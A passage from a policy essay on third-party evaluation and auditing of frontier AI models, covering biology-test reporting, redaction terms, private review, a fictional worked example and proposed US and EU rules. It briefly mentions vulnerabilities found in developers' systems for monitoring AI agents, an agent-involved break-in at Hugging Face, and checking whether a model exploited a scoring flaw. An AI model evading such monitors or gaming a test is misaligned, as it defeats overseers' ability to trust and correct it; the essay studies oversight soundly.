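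OpenAI's list omits a human baseline and statistical uncertainty, both of which STREAM covers. It is also "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and, unlike STREAM, doesn't require an outsider to check those concerns. Neither list covers who paid for the test or who approved the text. ISED's includes conflicts of interest, so an evaluator that wants a complete report should combine all three.

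### Comparing methods without exchanging questions

Evaluators could learn a lot from one another's tests, but sharing the questions would create more copies of dangerous material. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* describes a way to compare methods without sharing the questions. The group includes people from organisations in China, the European Union, the UK and the United States that evaluate biological capabilities. NTI runs it with Concordia AI, and SecureBio gives technical advice.

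Members may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and only at a general level. They can't share exact prompts, laboratory advice or ways to bypass safeguards, even anonymously. The membership list is private, and nobody may attribute a remark to a person or organisation, so members can speak frankly about the weaknesses of published tests.

The group plans to work out which settings must match for two results to be comparable. For example, the same model can score differently when its reasoning effort is set to "high" instead of "max", and evaluators don't always report the setting. The group also plans a shared template for reports and an exercise in which every member interprets the same result. If one member would release the model and another wouldn't, they can find out whether they disagree about the evidence, the likely attacker or the acceptable risk.

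These rules keep the discussion safe but limit what the group can find. It can't discover an error in a secret answer key. As NTI acknowledges, better reporting can show that two evaluators used different procedures, but can't establish that their tests measure the same ability. The group also depends on what its members' organisations publish, so it will learn least about the most secretive ones.

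### Who may redact a report

SecureBio withholds material as hazardous if it belongs to the BioTIER refusal set or if consultation with people from universities, civil society and governments indicates that it is hazardous. BioTIER is SecureBio's own product, so requiring the outside consultation for every disputed passage would be better. Developers can have confidential information removed, but not bad results. Where publication is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also corrects its errors publicly.

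A developer can still give a respectable reason for removing an embarrassing result, such as a safeguard failure, by arguing that publishing it would help attackers. That may be true of the details, but the evaluator can usually report that the safeguard failed, and how often, without explaining how. Since SecureBio has to say whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions, it would be hard to hide the failure altogether without readers noticing.

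METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, accepted much weaker terms for a pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Each sent one researcher for three weeks to examine how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers of the summary have no good way to judge how much is missing or whether it matters.

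The evaluators said the pilot wasn't meant to give the public full transparency, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. They expect more openness in future. OpenAI may also have required the strict terms in return for deep access to its internal code and documents, since developers worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The exchange was defensible for a first trial because OpenAI could act on the full report, but the public learned little about how well OpenAI monitors its agents.

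OpenAI accepted a better condition at about the same time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about the break-in at Hugging Face, opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. Two METR employees and one Redwood employee carried out the investigation. Such a statement takes one sentence and reveals nothing confidential. METR has sometimes given more detail. After its evaluation of GPT-5, Sato of METR listed three kinds of redacted material, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

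An evaluator can also lose some of its independence without giving the developer a veto over publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of them had the right to approve the public text, but each could redact its own non-public information, and METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have quietly withdrawn before approving the use of its information. METR admits that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it needs good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

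The worst of these terms lets a company withdraw without any public notice. A company could read METR's private report on it, dislike the findings and leave, and readers would see only the companies that stayed. Naming every participant at the start would fix this, though some companies might then refuse to join.

By November 2026 OpenAI had agreed to clearer rules for Apollo Research's embedded evaluation. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

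This is a large improvement on the summer pilot, but it depends on Apollo's willingness to complain about a company that controls its access. Terms still differ between evaluators, and Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Three former OpenAI safety researchers object that the whole arrangement makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden.

### Whether private review can replace publication

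Scientists usually trust a method because strangers can try to find fault with it. Because WMDP's questions are public, Ho and Berg could criticise it in detail, which they couldn't do with most of the developers' own tests. A reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement sees only what the evaluator provides, and may hold back criticism in the hope of being invited again.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that a few competent people with full access are enough. A biologist with clearance can check the answer key, and a second evaluator can test the same model with its own questions. Publishing a dangerous answer key would let more people critique it, but it would also give the answers to everyone else.

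The evidence for private review is indirect but encouraging. In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully when second teams repeated their measurements, though several other rules changed at the same time. METR's reviewers roughly halved one estimate of GPT-5.4's abilities after reading transcripts that the public hadn't seen. METR's *Updates* lists five outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In one, METR commented on whether Anthropic's redactions were appropriate, and METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice miscommunications among its staff. These reviews dealt with arguments about risk, so they are weaker evidence of how well a private reviewer would check a biology test.

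Expert reviewers can miss errors, as they did with FrontierMath. Epoch AI dealt with the errors without publishing the whole test, so private checking did work eventually, but by then developers had been quoting FrontierMath scores for more than a year.

A reviewer who reads more of the items is also more likely to find errors. If four of 40 answers in a key are wrong, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 30% chance of seeing none of the wrong ones, and a reviewer who checks 20 has about a 5% chance. An evaluator that advertises an outside review should therefore say how many items the reviewer read. A second evaluator with its own questions provides a more independent check, but it costs much more, and a different score may only reflect a different harness.

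Government institutes are natural reviewers of dangerous material, but they may pass copies on to others. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with partner institutes abroad, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. An evaluator should ask which of these rules would apply to its transcripts before handing them over.

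Private review is a good substitute for publishing dangerous questions and answers if the reviewer reads most of them and can disagree in public. Outsiders still need a public description of the method to compare the result with other tests, even if they fully trust the reviewer.

### One result in three versions

The fictional evaluator from earlier sections runs its 40 Sealed questions on Heron, an invented model. It publishes this version:

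> The test measured whether Heron can work out why biology experiments fail. Heron tried each of 40 private questions ten times, with a limit of 200,000 tokens per attempt. Without trained refusals, a near-final version answered correctly in 55% of attempts (95% confidence interval: 40% to 70%). Fifteen specialists averaged 31% on questions in their own fields. With the launch safeguards on, Heron answered correctly in 24 of 400 attempts (6%), but the rate was much higher in one subject. Staff biologists read all 24 correct answers and found no sign that Heron had exploited a flaw in the scoring. The developer paid a fixed fee and read a draft. The evaluator withheld the questions, the answers and the name of the weak subject because they are dangerous to publish, and one release date because it is confidential. Without the subject's name, readers can't fully judge how serious the weakness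 is. The other redactions don't affect the conclusions.

The customer's version names the weak subject. The 90 attempts at its nine questions produced 24 correct answers, a rate of 27%, while the other 310 attempts produced none. The developer also learns what kind of request gets past its safeguards, but it doesn't receive the questions or the answer key. If it did, it could block only those nine questions and leave the rest of the subject unprotected.

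After reading the draft, the developer asks the evaluator to delete the sentence about the weak subject because it might encourage attackers to look for it. Confidentiality is a poor reason to delete it, since the developer would hardly have objected to a sentence saying that the safeguards worked equally well in every subject. The risk of helping attackers is a better reason, so the evaluator asks an outside biosecurity expert about it. The evaluator keeps the sentence because the expert thinks it gives attackers little help without the subject's name, and that the 6% average alone would mislead everyone else.

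The restricted version contains the questions, the answer key, the 24 answers and the exact wording that got past the safeguards. A government institute and an outside biologist it chose may read this version on the evaluator's machines, but can't take copies. The biologist reads everything and decides that four of the 24 answers are wrong. The evaluator agrees and corrects all three versions. The overall rate falls to 5% and the rate in the weak subject to 22%. In a signed statement added to the public version, the biologist explains the correction and agrees that the remaining answers are too dangerous to publish.

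## What laws and standards ask of evaluators

Heron's developer bought its test voluntarily. Developers who do this usually want to learn about their model or to have a respected name on the result, and a careful evaluator serves both purposes better than a careless one. A legal duty to test also brings in developers who only want a document the regulator will accept, and they have good reason to buy the cheapest one.

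Evaluators still gain a lot from such a duty. They can hire specialists knowing that developers have to buy from somebody. A developer can no longer respond to a harsh report by giving up outside testing, but it can switch to a more lenient evaluator. As in Gujarat, a duty to hire an evaluator does little good if developers can choose freely and nobody checks the evaluator's work.

### What is in force and what is only proposed

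Four texts deal with outside evaluation of the most advanced models: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, an accord that six American companies signed at the White House, an Illinois law called SB 315, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Who must bring in an outsider | What the outsider examines |
|---|---|---|---|
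| EU code | Published in 2025, covers companies that sign it | Signatories | Models |
| White House accord | Signed, but not legally binding | The six companies | Whether internal controls work |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million a year | Whether the developer keeps to the law and its own safety framework |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Large developers | The same, plus the adequacy of the safeguards at the very largest |

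The EU code is the most explicit about testing. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This requirement helps a company that sells biology suites more than the accord or the Illinois law, under which auditors examine controls and records.

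### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to read the reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord contains no penalties, supervising agency or detailed technical standards for auditors. The commitment on auditors does not define "independent", so Anthropic could presumably name its business partner Accenture as its auditor or evaluator. The commitment also does not cover how an auditor protects hazardous material.

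On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start a month before they have standards to audit against. They could use the time to learn how the company works, but if they help to write the standards, they will later be auditing their own work. Four weeks is also little time to choose a new auditor, which favours firms that already work for the company. The companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

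### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the yearly audits it requires start a year later. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. New York's legislature initially passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

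The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including AI assistance with biological weapons. An auditor checks whether the developer follows it. If the developer promises an outside virology test before every release, the auditor will look for the results, but if the developer promises only to consider one, the minutes of a meeting may be enough. The act lists the subjects a framework must cover, so a developer must address outside testing, but it can promise very little and still pass the audit.

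Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the results. Owning shares in the other company would clearly break the first rule. It's less clear whether a joint business group like Accenture's with Anthropic would, because the text doesn't define "financial interest". The developer chooses its auditor and may keep the same one indefinitely.

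The security rules mostly protect the developer, which may forbid the auditor to take notes or copies and may require it to read documents on the developer's premises. These restrictions would also keep hazardous biological information from leaving the site, but the developer doesn't have to impose them. The law doesn't specifically require an auditor that brings its own test questions to protect them, although export controls may still apply.

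The penalties are too small to make developers buy good audits. Suppose a thorough audit costs $900,000 and a superficial one costs $150,000, so a developer saves $750,000 by choosing the superficial one. Even if the state rechecked one audit in five and fined the developer $3 million, the maximum for a repeat violation, whenever it found a superficial one, the expected fine would be only $600,000. The Senate's text provides for no routine rechecks and no fines for auditors. But it requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and to describe and justify the redactions, so outsiders may notice if the report is very thin.

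### The licensed verifiers of the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have a yearly audit on almost the same terms as in Illinois. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain an *independent verification organization*, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

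This verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. That is a much better question than whether the developer kept its promises, but evaluators can't yet answer it precisely. For example, a model might save 1,000 lives a year through better medicine and have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a pandemic that kills a million people. Its expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, so it would pass. If the chance were 1 in 500, the expected toll would be 2,000 and it would fail. No test described so far comes close to distinguishing those two probabilities.

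The verifier would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry and report its sources of funding and revenue. Developers would hire verifiers and presumably pay them, so the department would have to explain how a firm that depends on developers' fees can count as independent. The bill leaves the details to later regulations.

The reporting rules are firmer. The verifier would have to report at least every six months, sending each report to the department and the developer at the same time and describing any important limits on its access. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable conclusion, the verifier would have seven days to file a correction. It would also have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. These rules would leave a developer less room to hide a bad result than most of today's contracts do.

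The bill is weaker on hazardous content. It would let developers impose security rules to protect their trade secrets and have the department set up a secure way to submit reports, but it has no specific rules for storing dangerous test items or for isolating a model during a test, which failed at Irregular. It would also make verifiers keep the materials supporting each report for at least five years. In biology, those materials may include a model's correct answers to dangerous questions, so the department should let verifiers delete such text sooner and keep only the scores and settings.

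The bill could also block the Illinois audits before they begin. It would stop states from imposing new third-party auditing duties on developers, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 315 among the laws the bill targets. An evaluator hiring for 2028 should therefore not rely on demand from Illinois alone.

### How much confidence an audit gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell whether an auditor reached a conclusion after reading a few documents or after months inside a company, since the conclusion can be the same either way.

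- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly examines a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements, and an assessment of the company as a whole.
- AAL-3 takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted.
- AAL-4 allows the auditor to rule out that the company deceived it about anything important.

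Suppose a company tells its auditor that it filters dangerous biological answers. At AAL-1, the auditor might test the filter on the version it received. At AAL-2, it might also read internal records and ask staff about who can use an unfiltered version. At AAL-4, it would have to rule out that the company had prepared a special system for the audit. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet.

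The paper also finds gaps in current practice. Most outside assessments use only public information and products, which rarely reveal the exact test conditions or whether someone softened a bad finding. Companies that give more access do so under individual contracts that are seldom public, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Tests of a model alone miss risks that depend on how a company uses the model internally and protects it from theft.

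Conclusions also go out of date within days or weeks as companies change their systems. The paper recommends that a finding lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer hold. A yearly audit suits matters that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release, but it is too infrequent for models that are replaced within months.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if audits became compulsory. Its recommendations therefore deserve more scepticism than its description of the gaps, which other evidence supports. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only six days at OpenAI and couldn't query the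 model involved.

### Whether to license evaluators

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, argues that fixed testing rules would soon be obsolete. Under its approach, competing verifiers could keep improving their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work fails in practice.

Revoking licences after failures is a slow way to find bad verifiers, because catastrophes are rare. If a careless verifier's customers had a 2% chance of a disaster each year, the verifier would still have an 82% chance of a clean record after ten years. The FRONTIER Act has a better check, which would let the department order a new assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. If the department did this for a random sample, the checks would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

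*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a permanent "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. The paper also proposes a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for specialties. Accreditation can still reward paperwork over skill, and the paper warns that auditing could become a checkbox exercise.

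The main objection to licensing is that there may be too few licensed firms. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the newsletter writer amuse, compares the bill to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage works like a ban. The numbers are hypothetical, but the field is small. Start-ups would be exempt at first because only the very largest developers would need a licensed verifier. A company that grew past the threshold would have as little as 90 days to hire one.

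Licensing is also harder on small evaluators, because much of its cost is the same for everyone. If compliance cost $500,000 a year, it would take 25% of a specialist's $2 million revenue but 1% of a consultancy's $50 million. The bill would let a licensed verifier subcontract work to such a specialist. The specialist wouldn't need its own licence, but would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality for its part of the work.

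If a few large firms dominated verification, regulators would find it hard to punish them. Suppose there are four licensed verifiers, and a developer can't use two of them because of conflicts of interest. If the department revoked a third verifier's licence, the developer would have only one left, which could charge what it liked. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, would report each year on verifiers' capacity, barriers to entry and independence, which would reveal the problem but not solve it.

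Under the bill, if a model that a licensed verifier had assessed contributed to a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Small firms would benefit from this protection, because few could afford to judge a pandemic risk without it. But it also removes a reason to be careful. Oddly, a verifier could still face a lawsuit for negligence that contributed to $10 million of damage, but not for negligence that contributed to a catastrophe. A better rule would make protection depend on following specific safety practices, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends.

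Congressman Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review instead, according to amuse. OpenAI supports third-party audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Under government review, developers could no longer choose their evaluator, but the government would have to recruit from the same small group of experts. Licensing seems worth trying if the department grants licences by specialty, so that virologists needn't also be experts in corporate governance, and repeats a sample of the evaluators' work. Without these conditions, licensing could mostly protect the firms that got their licences first.

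### Questions for a buyer or an official

| Question for the evaluator | Requirement behind it | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Will you judge the safeguards themselves, or only whether the developer followed its own rules? | Illinois audits cover compliance; the FRONTIER bill adds adequacy | "We certify that the model is safe," after a compliance audit |
| What shares, contracts and other business connect you to the developer and the AI industry? | Illinois bans financial interests; the bill requires independence from the industry | "Our fee doesn't depend on the result," and nothing more |
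| Who will do the work, and have they tested this kind of risk before? | The EU code asks for qualified evaluators; Illinois asks for demonstrated competence | A list of senior partners with no biologist for a biology test |
| What access did you ask for and not get? | The bill requires reports to describe important limits | "The developer cooperated fully," without details |
| What would make your conclusion invalid, and how soon would you report it? | The bill allows seven days | "We'll look at it in next year's audit" |
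| Who has repeated any of your work? | The bill allows the government to order repeat assessments | Nobody outside the firm |
| Where do you keep dangerous material, and when do you delete it? | The bill requires five years of records but has no specific storage rules for test items | One period for every file, whatever it contains |
| Who can redact your report, and will readers learn why? | Illinois requires a description of redactions and the reasons for them | The developer decides, and the contract keeps its reasons secret |
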